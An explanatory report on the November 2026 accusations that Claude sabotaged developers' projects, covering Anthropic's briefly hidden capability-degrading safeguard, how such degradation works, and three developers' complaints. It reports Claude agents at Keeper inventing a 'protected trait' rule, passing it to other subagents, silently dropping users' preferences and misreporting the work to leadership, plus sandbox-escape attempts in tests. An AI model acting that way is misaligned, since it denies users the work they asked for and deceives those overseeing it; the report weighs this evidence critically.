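# The November 2026 accusations that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage developers' projects

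## The dispute and the terms it turns on

In late November 2026, several software developers accused Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, of selling models that quietly damage their work. Most of the complaints concerned machine-learning research (building and training AI models), and some of the accusers said Anthropic had trained Claude to do the damage. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) quotes a denial from Edwin Wee Arbus of the company's communications team: "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." Arbus attributed the reports to ordinary mistakes and to Claude's tendency, on long tasks, to stick too rigidly to rules it has set itself. He also admitted that for two days in June 2026 Anthropic had secretly limited what an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, would do for some AI researchers, and called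 that a mistake.

Anthropic sells AI models, and many of the people who complained were trying to build or improve their own. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, found Reddit users who reported the same trouble and generally saw it as a move against competitors.

### Timeline

- 9 June 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its safeguards included one that weakened the model's answers on building advanced AI and did not tell the user.
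- 10 June: Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguard after an outcry among researchers. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), Arbus says that these safeguards have since then either blocked a request openly or passed it to another model with a notice.
- 9 November: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and announced that it had held back some of the model's AI-research skills during training.
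- 24 November: Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the company MagicPath, who had earlier worked for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models will "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of research. The post drew nearly three million views, by the count in MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude sabotages AI research after viral claims* (2026). Anthropic's shares had begun trading in New York five days before, as Faisal (2026), in *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, noted.
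- 25 November: Arbus replied to Schirano that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, and pointed to the announced training limit on Fable 5.2.
- 27 November: A developer who posts as Astropulse published a comparison of two image models, one built with Claude and a better one built with a Google model. The same day Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating service Keeper, wrote that Claude had tampered with his company's matching software.
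- 28 November (still the evening of the 27th in the United States): Arbus published the longer statement with the denial and the admission.
- 30 November: The story was still travelling. Webrazzi's *Anthropic, Claude'un çalışmaları kasıtlı olarak sabote ettiği iddialarını reddetti* (2026) took it to Turkish readers, with the denial and the acknowledged limits side by side.

### The products

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same model, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same of the first versions in June. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos, which has some of those safeguards lifted.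 This matters to the dispute because a habit the model learned in training should appear under both names.

Claude Opus 5.5 belongs to a cheaper line of Anthropic models. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, it scored 45.5 per cent, close to Fable 5.2's 49.1 per cent, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Opus 5.5 is relevant to the dispute because Anthropic describes the AI-research skills it held back in Fable 5.2 as about at the level of Opus 5.5.

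Many developers use these models on their own files through a program called Claude Code. The two rival models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.8 per cent on the same programming test, and Google's Gemini Neon. Schirano wrote "DoNotSabotage", a skill (a reusable set of instructions that Claude loads for a kind of task) that sends Claude's work to one of these rivals. Astropulse went further and had Gemini Neon inspect the code Claude had written.

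### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. Claude Code turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The developer types an instruction, and Claude Code passes it to the model with a list of available actions, such as opening a file, searching the project, editing lines or running a command. The model replies with an action, and Claude Code carries it out and sends back the result, such as an error message, for the model to use in its next reply. The loop ends when the model replies with a final report instead of an action. A small fix may take ten rounds, and a large job may take many hundreds.

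A model can take in only so much text at a time. For Fable 5 the limit is a million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. A big task runs well past that, so the agent keeps notes in files and rereads them later. Anthropic counted the use of such notes among the model's strengths in its launch announcement for Fable 5. Some of the notes may be rules that the agent wrote and the user has never seen, and that affect all the work that follows. The agent can also hand parts of the job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work in parallel and report back. At the end the user gets a summary based partly on other summaries.

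No one can read everything at this scale. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the payments company Stripe had reported that Fable 5 made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need about nineteen months to read the whole codebase. Only some of the lines will have changed, but even those represent more than two months of a team's work. Most users read the closing report, try the program and look over a few of the edits. The session log, the full record of what the agent did and why, is even longer than the edits.

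The agent also doesn't stop to ask about each decision. Users complained when models checked in too often, as Breunig (2026) points out in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, so models now make assumptions and continue. Users notice a bad choice immediately if it crashes the program, but they may not notice for weeks if it only makes the program slower or its results a little worse. When they do find the problem, there is no obvious sign of how it got there.

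### Five explanations for one slow script

Suppose a developer asks Claude to write a script that trains an image model. Such a script feeds the model a small batch of pictures, measures the error in its output, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The job should take eight hours on the developer's machine, but it takes forty-eight. Claude's closing report had described the script as finished and working. The developer eventually finds that the script reloads pictures from the disk one by one each time it needs them, which leaves the graphics chip that does the computing idle for five-sixths of the time.

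The slow script may have been an honest mistake, meaning that nothing in the model's training, instructions or reasoning aimed to make it slow. The agent used a simple way of loading pictures, common in beginners' tutorials, confirmed that the script ran, and never timed it. What Anthropic calls overcaution also counts as an honest mistake, though less obviously. If the agent had decided early on to check every picture for damage before use, and had kept to that rule on every pass, it would have added the slow step on purpose, but not in order to slow the script. To the developer, who never saw the rule, this would look the same as deliberate slowing.

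A refusal is an open statement that the model or the service will not do the task, and it should be the easiest of the five to recognise. According to KIberblick's account of Anthropic's documentation, when the service blocks a request because it might help to build a competing AI model, the reply carries the label "refusal" and the category "frontier_llm". Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the block. A plain refusal leaves the developer with no script rather than a slow one. A visible fallback can produce a slow script, because the service passes the request to a weaker model, which can write a poor script even when it does its best. The service must then have given a notice, though a developer who left the agent running overnight may well have missed it.

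Hidden degradation means that the service weakens the model's answers on certain topics during use, without telling the user. The withdrawn safeguard on Fable 5 worked this way. Hidden degradation can explain the slow script only if some part of Anthropic's system classed the request as AI research and interfered with the answer, and if the same model would write a fast script for the same request without that interference.

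A trained-in limit makes a model weaker at a skill for every user, because its developer held the skill back during training. Nothing further happens when a request arrives. Anthropic announced a limit of this kind on Fable 5.2, giving as examples improving the architecture of large language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that run directly on an AI chip. The script was slow because of a fault in fetching pictures from a disk, not a badly written kernel, which the limit would explain well. Anthropic also says that the limit does not affect traditional machine-learning research or agentic coding, so it could explain the fault only if it reached further than the company announced. KIberblick thinks that Anthropic cannot rule this out, since nobody can say exactly where such a limit ends.

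The last explanation is sabotage, which here means deliberately making work worse while presenting it as properly done. It requires more than any of the other explanations. The model must have been able to write the fast script, written the slow one because it was slow, and passed it off as sound in the closing report. "Deliberately" is an awkward word for a language model, but it need not imply anything about an inner life. Damage counts as deliberate here if it was the aim of the training, the instructions or the model's own reasoning, and not a by-product of something else.

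Hidden degradation is close to this. A model whose answers the service has weakened may still be doing the best it can, and in that sense it is not working against anyone. But the company that weakened it has deliberately made the work worse and let it pass for normal service. Pearl remarks that definitions of sabotage vary, and they vary most on this case. If the word covers the company's conduct as well as the model's, the June safeguard counts as sabotage.

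### Three claims within the word "sabotage"

People who say "Claude sabotages research" may therefore mean different things, depending on who they think decided to cause the damage. Schirano's post holds Anthropic accountable but does not say who made that decision. Pearl quotes a Reddit user who was more definite and blamed "something engineered into the models".

One claim is that Anthropic trained the sabotage into Claude, either by rewarding it for writing bad code when the task looked like AI research or by teaching it to do so from examples. The tendency would then be part of the model itself, so it would also affect customers who use Fable 5.2 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. This is a much graver charge than a trained-in limit, because Claude would be able to write the fast script but would write the slow one instead.

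Another possibility is that Anthropic applies the sabotage while the model is in use. The model itself would help normally, but separate software would pick out certain requests and spoil the answers. Anthropic could switch this software on or off within hours, without retraining the model, as the one-day retreat in June showed. The company could also target particular topics or customers, so if one developer could not reproduce the slow script, that would not clear it of another's complaint.

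The remaining possibility is that nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude to write slow training scripts, but it picked up the tendency as a side effect of training for other things. It might, for instance, have extended a general wariness about dangerous AI into a reluctance to help build any AI. Models have tried other things that their developers did not train them to do, such as breaking out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a model runs during a test. Gangwar reports that Mythos 5.2 attempted this in about 3.1 per cent of Anthropic's trials with a deliberately weakened sandbox, and its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, in 21 per cent. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic rated the June models' tendency to betray a user's intentions as "very low", which does not rule it out.

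Arbus's two best-known sentences do not address this last claim. Arbus said that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", which answers the charge about training, and that Anthropic does not degrade answers while the model is in use, which answers the charge about the service. Both statements could be true, and Arbus could be entirely sincere, and the model could still have made the developer's script slow.

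## The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Hidden degradation is the only one of the five explanations for the slow script that Anthropic has admitted to doing. It did so for about two days in June 2026, on a narrow range of requests, and announced the practice in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the document in which a developer reports a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. The passage that caused the outcry was on page 13 of 319, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* pointed out.

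### What Anthropic announced

Most of Fable 5's new safeguards were visible to users. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions.

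Another safeguard covered work on the most advanced language models, known as frontier models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's description of it on 10 June. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would answer requests for such work itself, but less effectively, rather than hand them to another model.

Anthropic gave three examples of the work it meant: building pretraining pipelines, which feed text to a language model in the first and largest stage of its training; distributed training infrastructure, the software that spreads this training over many chips; and the design of those chips. A script that trains a small image model falls outside all three, so the safeguard should not have affected it unless the detector made a mistake.

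*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, quoted Anthropic's reasons for the limits. Anthropic said that recent models had become able to speed up their own development. It worried that Claude would help other companies build systems as risky as its own, perhaps without matching safeguards, but admitted it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban by technical means would avoid helping the developers most willing to ignore it.

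Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, coming from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30 per cent of it would be affected. Companies that build language models probably use Claude more than the average customer, which would lower that share, but Anthropic gave no figure for it.

### How the three methods work

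Anthropic named three methods of interfering with a language model's replies: prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives; steering vectors, which change the calculations it performs on that text; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. All three need a detector that first decides whether a request concerns frontier language models. The detector could flag, for example, a user who wants code to spread the training of a large language model over a thousand chips.

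In prompt modification, software on Anthropic's servers rewrites the user's request before it reaches the model. The software might add an instruction to keep the advice general, or remove details about the chips that a good answer would need. The user's screen still shows the original message, so the reply looks like a poor answer to it.

Steering vectors change the model's internal calculations. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, *h*. To find the pattern that goes with a trait, such as writing code like a beginner, researchers can run the model on examples with and without the trait, average the lists for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector, *v*. While the model is answering a flagged request, the service replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* at one or more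 layers, where α sets the strength of the push. This shifts the reply towards the trait, so with the beginner trait the user sees fluent code that is worse than it could have been. The request stays as the user wrote it, and the model goes back to normal when the service stops adding *v*.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes a model's weights, or a small part of them, and takes less computation than full training, which adjusts them all. In a common version, low-rank adaptation, engineers leave a large table of weights, *W*, unchanged and train two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*. They then add the product of the thin tables to the original, giving *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold only 320,000, about a third of 1 per cent as many.

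Anthropic could train such an add-on before launch on mediocre answers about language-model training, and load it only for flagged requests. Unlike a limit trained into the model itself, the add-on leaves the full-strength model available to the next user. The user with the thousand chips believes the normal Fable 5 is answering, and nothing in the reply reveals the extra weights.

The method affects who is doing the damage. If Anthropic added an instruction to hold back, and the model followed it while presenting the answer as its best, the model itself would be committing sabotage. Its written reasoning might also reveal the instruction. With a steering vector or an add-on, the model could be trying as hard as ever with reduced abilities.

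Anthropic introduced its list with "such as", so it was unclear which method it used. It was also vague about what a weakened answer would look like. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* described the result as "faulty", but Anthropic had written only about limiting the model's effectiveness. That could mean shallow advice, which an expert would probably recognise, or code with errors that might stay in a project for months. According to the passage, Claude would "still respond helpfully", and the safeguard would have little effect on its behaviour except to make it less useful for developing frontier models.

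The card's assessment of the model's welfare gives some evidence of what the interference did to the model. Anthropic reports there that early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and that the model showed apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase these signs of distress. Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it, and the model behind Fable 5 raised several concerns.

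### The objections

In a discussion of the *System Card* on the forum Hacker News, a reader quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone had posted the document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that within hours researchers, developers and policy experts were attacking Anthropic on social media, including people who usually side with the company on AI safety.

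Many objected that Anthropic was deceiving people who paid for Fable 5, which cost twice as much as the current Opus models. A Reddit user quoted by Gizmodo would have accepted a refusal or an error message, but called the hidden limits "taking your money and poisoning your code base". In a post quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning work without telling the user. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained in a post reproduced by Futurism that the model would get worse in a way the average engineer would not notice.

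Lambert went further and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". In AI safety, "misaligned" usually describes a model that doesn't behave as people want. Here the model would have behaved as Anthropic wanted, but against its user's interests.

In another section of the system card, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies of its own accord, and judged that the model was unlikely to have goals that would lead to this. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that concern about this risk was in tension with the new restrictions. Anthropic was treating covert damage by the model as a danger while covertly limiting the model's help to some of the same companies.

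Understanding AI also reported fears that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model (measure its abilities with standard tests). A group testing how well Fable 5 could build a training pipeline might unknowingly test the weakened version and publish a score that was too low. Even unaffected results would be in doubt, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it or the model had made a mistake.

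Mowshowitz thought this doubt would do more harm than the safeguard. If the safeguard affected 0.03 per cent of requests but people worried about it on 3 per cent, he argued, openly moving ten times as many requests to a weaker model would be less disruptive. The argument still applied in November, when the June passage recirculated among developers who suspected Claude of sabotaging their projects.

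The likely harm to safety research is harder to judge. Lambert argued that society needs people outside the leading companies who understand how to build advanced models, and that Anthropic was weakening the tool they used. His objection fits the announced scope well, since researchers who build open language models also need pretraining pipelines. Some other complaints fit that scope less well. Goldman quoted a post in which Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. By Anthropic's description, the hidden safeguard did not cover that work, although the visible biology safeguard might have stopped it.

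The last objection concerned competition. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would increase its lead by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried. Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing little more than a week earlier, as Goldman noted, and Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion. It clearly had a commercial interest in slowing its rivals. This does not show that its safety concern was insincere, because a company that believed rival models were dangerous would have both a commercial and a safety reason for the same policy.

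Mowshowitz defended the underlying restriction, arguing that Anthropic was entitled to stop customers from using its product to build competing ones, whether its motive was safety, business or both. But that argument would equally justify an open refusal, and most of the critics' anger was about the secrecy.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic explained its choice in a post on ClaudeDevs, its X account for developers. Willison (2026) reproduced the post on 11 June. Anthropic said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and that a visible safeguard would have taken longer to make robust because users can test its limits. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and catch very few harmless requests.

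The reasoning is sound, though limited. Someone trying to evade a safeguard can see from a notice that the last attempt failed, and can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. Mowshowitz quoted a user who said, probably as a joke, that Fable 5 would help with research into how AI models work as long as the request never contained the word "improve". To resist such rewording, a visible safeguard has to cover more requests, including many harmless ones. Fable 5's biology safeguard already did so. When a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the service switched to the weaker model.

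Hiding the safeguard also removed a check on its accuracy. People who receive a notice on a harmless request can complain, and Anthropic can use the complaints to correct the classifier. Anthropic expected few false positives, but without notices, its customers could not report the ones that occurred.

Mowshowitz also argued that every AI company limits some of its models' answers in ways users cannot see, for example to avoid sexual or violent content. This weakens the claim that Anthropic had done something entirely new. But weakened training code may look complete, whereas a reader can usually tell when a story has avoided violence.

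### What Anthropic reversed

Anthropic changed course late on Wednesday, 10 June, according to Understanding AI. It told Maxwell Zeff of WIRED, whom Willison credited with the news, that it would make the safeguards visible. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". It gave the same apology to Goldman at Fortune and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

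Anthropic kept its limits on Fable 5's help with frontier language models, but it would now tell users when those limits applied. According to the revised card, Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to the latest Opus model and tell the user which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have another model answer. Users who think the classifier has made a mistake can report it.

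Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly settled. He thought Anthropic had handled the reversal far better than the explanation, in which it should have taken more responsibility for how the error happened.

### Whether the hidden safeguard affected anyone

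The hidden safeguard was running when Fable 5 went on sale. In the revised card, Anthropic describes how the version "we launched" affected the model and says it worked by "runtime modification" of Claude's capabilities, meaning it changed them during use. Anthropic then replaced this version with the visible one.

The start date is therefore 9 June, but the end is less exact. In the ClaudeDevs post, Anthropic promised that visible fallbacks would begin "this week". In the revised card, dated 11 June, it described the change as already made. This fits the two days that Anthropic later gave, if the card was accurate on the day it appeared. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June for an unrelated reason, a US government export-control directive. Anyone who wanted to repeat a suspicious request after the change, to see whether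 the answer improved, therefore had very little time.

Anthropic estimated before launch that the safeguard would affect 0.03 per cent of requests, or about 300 in every million. If that estimate was roughly right, the safeguard weakened some answers during those two days. Anthropic gave no count of actual cases in its apology or in the list of changes to the card, and it did not offer in the apology to tell the affected customers.

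None of the June accounts by Goldman, Willison, Lambert or Mowshowitz describes a user who proved they were affected. Mowshowitz saw many people on X insist that the true rate must have been well above 0.03 per cent, but they had no way to measure it. Getting a better answer to the same request after the safeguard was gone would have proved little, because the quality of a model's answers can vary by chance.

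The public learned of the hidden safeguard from the system card, where Anthropic described it and stated that it would not pass requests to another model. Engadget instead reported that researchers had noticed Fable 5 quietly passing requests to a weaker model, and that the model's documentation did not mention this.

### How far disclosure answers the charge of secrecy

Anthropic disclosed the policy publicly, including the kind of work affected, the possible methods, an estimate of the scale, and the fact that users would not be notified. Gizmodo called the company "upfront" about this. The disclosure did Anthropic considerable harm, since it led directly to the outcry and the retreat, and a company that wanted to sabotage its customers in secret would have had little reason to make it.

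But few customers read page 13 of a 319-page document. Far more were likely to see the launch announcement, where Anthropic listed the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one of these sent a request to Opus 4.8. The announcement did not mention the hidden safeguard. Anthropic also wrote that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5, the version for approved organisations. This may have been accurate on average, but it was misleading for anyone whose request triggered the hidden safeguard, because they would have received a weaker answer without a fallback.

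Anthropic disclosed in the card that Fable 5 might weaken some answers, but it kept each instance secret. Even a customer who had read the whole card could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened, which they needed to know to decide whether to trust its code.

On 11 June Anthropic replaced the original disclosure in the card with a description of the visible safeguard. It noted the replacement in a list of changes at the front, but did not mention there that the first version of the safeguard had been invisible to users. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under the old safeguard, as no longer relevant. Willison, Lambert and Mowshowitz had quoted the original wording at length when it was published.

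## What the developers alleged and the evidence they gave

By late November 2026, developers had known for more than five months that Anthropic had once secretly weakened some of Claude's answers. This made new suspicions easy to believe, but it was not evidence of what had happened in any particular project. The developers who complained gave very different amounts of evidence, and the most widely read complaint included almost none.

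### Pietro Schirano's warning

In the 24 November post, Schirano accused Claude models in general of sabotaging research and wrote that Anthropic "should be held accountable". The post got millions of views and, by Faisal's count, more than 18,000 likes. According to Deccan Chronicle, Schirano also said that Claude, when confronted, would admit that "it was a mistake" but would not explain it.

Schirano worked for Anthropic, probably as a contractor. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) cites his X profile, which mentions past work at the company, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, adds that his LinkedIn profile lists it as contract work. Faisal calls him a former employee, which may suggest a whistleblower, but in the passages that news sites quoted, Schirano wrote as a user of Claude and did not claim any inside knowledge of how Anthropic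 trains it.

Those passages also don't name a project, a task or a version of Claude, so a reader can't check the claim. The version matters because Anthropic has announced a trained-in limit on AI research for Fable 5.2 but not for Opus 5.5. To support "at every stage", Schirano would have needed an example from each part of a research project: collecting data, writing and running the training code, and measuring the result.

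Schirano took the problem seriously enough to build a workaround, the "DoNotSabotage" skill. But Claude has to load and follow the skill, so Schirano was relying on the accused model to hand the work over to a rival. That could help if Claude only spoils research it does itself, but it would do little against a model that worked against its user at every opportunity. Schirano could also have used the skill to gather evidence, by giving Claude and a rival the same task several times and publishing all the results. News reports of the skill mention no such comparison.

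Arbus replied to the post, asking for details and inviting Schirano to call. Schirano apparently called, according to 凤凰网, which does not report what they discussed. The post gave no example, so it is one experienced developer's impression of a tool he knew well. It mainly prompted other people to recheck their own code.

### Astropulse's two image models

Astropulse, one of them, wrote that he had been sceptical and had tested the claim on a project of his own, as KIberblick reported. He posted the result on the evening of 26 November in the United States, when it was already the 27th in Europe, so reports give both dates. Xinya Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), an experiment prompted by the accusations, quotes his verdict as "ITS VERY VERY REAL WTF" and reports that the post had 1.2 million views.

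Faisal attributes one complaint to a developer posting as "Jacob", who is almost certainly Astropulse. Jacob and Astropulse both posted on 26 November, called the problem "very very real", and compared the same two models at the same points in their training, so the two names should count as one complaint.

The post compared two image models. Astropulse had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and had built the other with Gemini Neon and trained it for 4,000. A step is one adjustment to the model, based on one batch of pictures. More steps usually give a better model, up to a point, but in this comparison the model built with Gemini Neon was better despite having a sixth as many steps.

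Astropulse also said that Claude's code contradicted its own documentation, kept recomputing text embeddings that he had told Claude to cache, and left high-resolution samples out of the training. Only some of these faults could explain the worse pictures.

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a caption, and the image model uses it as a description of the picture. The numbers stay the same unless the caption or the program that converts it changes, so a well-written script computes them once and caches them (stores them for reuse). If a script goes through 10,000 captioned pictures 20 times, it does 10,000 conversions with a cache and 200,000 without one. The extra conversions take time and electricity, but the model receives the same numbers either way, so recomputing them would slow each step without making the model worse after a given number of steps.

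Leaving out high-resolution samples could make the model worse, because a model learns fine detail from pictures that contain it, and 20,000 extra steps on coarser pictures would not make up for the loss. A programmer may also leave out large pictures for an ordinary reason, such as to keep the graphics chip from running out of memory. Knowing what Astropulse had asked for, and whether Claude mentioned the omission, would help to distinguish a poor choice from a concealed one.

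The mismatch between the documentation and the code is the evidence most relevant to the charge of sabotage, because sabotage requires presenting bad work as sound. If the documentation said that the script used every picture but the code left some out, the documentation gave the user a false account of the work. The same mismatch can arise when an agent writes the documentation early, changes the code later and doesn't update the documentation. Anyone with the session log could check the order of these changes.

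Astropulse then had Gemini Neon inspect his other projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that he concluded Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". According to KIberblick, he said the audit had found "active decisions" to slow his tools down. He reported that inference, the use of a finished model to produce pictures, ran at 1.6 times its previous speed once he had removed Claude's changes.

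This is the best measurement in his case, because it compares the same software before and after a change. How much it proves depends on what "removing" meant. If Astropulse restored the code as it had been before Claude worked on it, then Claude had made his software slower. If Gemini Neon rewrote the slow parts, the gain shows only that the code had room for improvement, as much working software does. It would also help to know whether the faster version's pictures were as good, because image programs can often run faster by reducing quality.

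Astropulse said he would stop using Anthropic's models "until this is provably resolved". MadRobot, KIberblick and Faisal mention no published code, training images or session logs in their accounts. Without those, nobody else could repeat either training run.

### What the side-by-side comparison leaves uncontrolled

The comparison is inexact because the amount of training in a step can vary. If Claude's script used 8 pictures per step, its model would have processed 192,000 pictures after 24,000 steps, counting repeats. If Gemini Neon's script used 64, its model would have processed 256,000 after 4,000 steps. These batch sizes are invented, but they show how the model with fewer steps could have had more training.

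Other settings matter as much. The learning rate determines how far the script moves the model's numbers in each step. If it is too low, the model barely improves over thousands of steps, and if it is too high, the model may jump past good solutions or get worse. Training from an existing image model also takes far fewer steps than training from scratch. A bad choice of any of these could ruin a training run even if nobody intended it.

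If Gemini Neon's script used the high-resolution samples and Claude's did not, the two models learned from different data. That might be the damage Astropulse was complaining about. But this one fault would then explain much of the visible difference between the pictures, so the comparison could not count as evidence separate from the fault.

Chance also affects the results. A training script uses a random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the pictures, so the same code with a different seed produces a somewhat different model. The seed would rarely account for a gap this large if everything else had been equal. But with one training run on each side, nobody can say how much the results would normally vary.

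The order of the two attempts also favoured Gemini Neon. After seeing Claude fail, Astropulse could describe the task better, warn against particular mistakes and leave out ideas that had not worked. If Gemini Neon could read Claude's code, it could also have avoided the faults in it. A second attempt by Claude in a fresh session might have improved on the first for the same reasons.

Even a comparison without these flaws would show only that Gemini Neon did this job better than Claude, which could be because models have different strengths. To show sabotage, Astropulse would also have needed evidence that Claude could have written the better script and chose not to.

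### The matching software at Keeper

Jake Kozloski, who runs Keeper, a dating service that uses AI to match its members, gave more evidence than anyone else, though his complaint had little to do with AI research. On 27 November he wrote that he had asked Gemini Neon to check the company's code for "subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". He said the audit found that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated skin-tone preferences in the model that predicts whom they will find attractive. He also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimates people's IQ.

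*Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) describes the records that Kozloski released over the next day, which were excerpts from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the code's change history. Kozloski arranged them as a timeline that begins on 15 October, when an engineer told Claude to test every preference members had stated about looks, naming hair colour, eye colour and skin tone. On 20 October, Keeper's head of machine learning asked Claude to include both members' ethnicities in the model and to keep each feature unless it made the predictions less accurate, and Claude agreed.

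About an hour later, a subagent planning the work labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", a term from discrimination law for characteristics, such as race, that employers and landlords may not hold against people. Keeper's instruction had been to use ethnicity unless it did harm, but the subagent changed this to blocking it unless the company's leaders approved it. Half an hour after that, another subagent, assigned to criticise the plan, extended the rule to skin tone.

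On 22 October Claude recorded in its log that the restriction would stand unless the head of machine learning objected. It then shortened a Slack update for the company's leaders, and the shorter version left out the mention of skin tone, which might have prompted an objection. Later that day Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences should stay, while another subagent was removing them and describing the change as a correction.

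*Claude secretly rewrites dating app code* (Mark, 2026), a finance blog post that repeats Kozloski's account, adds that this subagent had instructions not to make design decisions. It also identifies the model as Claude Opus 5.5.

The last entry is from 19 November, when Claude drafted an update telling the company's leaders that all stated preferences were working. The draft did not mention the exclusions. According to Mark, Claude wrote in its own notes at the time that the software was dropping skin-tone preferences, and another agent later copied the restriction into a new project.

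Kozloski also shared a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code on a made-up case and checks the result. In the test, an imaginary member had marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important". The software discarded the whole entry, so the preference for blue eyes was lost along with the one for light skin. In its own evaluation, Keeper found that about 6.5 per cent of the members who had written down preferences about looks had lost some in this way. Mark reports that nearly a quarter of the lost entries also contained unrelated traits, such as hair colour or build. If each affected member lost one entry, roughly 15 in every 1,000 members with written preferences lost a preference that had nothing to do with skin.

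The unit test is good evidence of what the software did, regardless of who wrote it or why. It also suggests that part of the damage was accidental. Objecting to sorting people by race is no reason to delete a preference for blue eyes, so a crude filter seems to have deleted it by mistake.

### How far the Keeper logs support the charge

The Keeper logs come closer to showing sabotage, meaning deliberate damage passed off as sound work, than anything Schirano or Astropulse produced. Claude could do what Keeper wanted, since it only had to leave the preferences in place. The subagents wrote down the rule that removed the preferences, so the removal was not accidental. The 19 November draft for the company's leaders stated that everything worked.

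Kozloski concluded that Claude had invented an ethical rule and laundered it through its subagents. "Laundered" implies that Claude used the subagents to hide where the rule came from, but the logs allow a more innocent reading. Subagents are copies of a model, and one copy does not automatically know what another has done. The copy that assured the engineer may not have known that another was deleting the preferences. Once the planning subagent had written the rule down, a later copy could also have mistaken it for a decision by Keeper. The rule would then have seemed more authoritative at each handover without any copy trying to disguise it.

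The November draft is harder to explain in this way, because Claude's notes reportedly contained the truth. If the copy that wrote the draft had read those notes first, it gave the company's leaders an assurance that its own records contradicted. Otherwise, it made a careless claim about work it had not checked.

The logs also come from one side of the dispute. Kozloski selected and ordered the excerpts, and a message he left out could change the meaning of the others. For example, an engineer might have approved the restriction elsewhere. Kozloski has offered to show the records to independent researchers in a live screen-sharing session, where they could confirm that the messages exist and ask to see the surrounding ones. A complete copy of the logs would be better because researchers could also search for messages he had not shown them.

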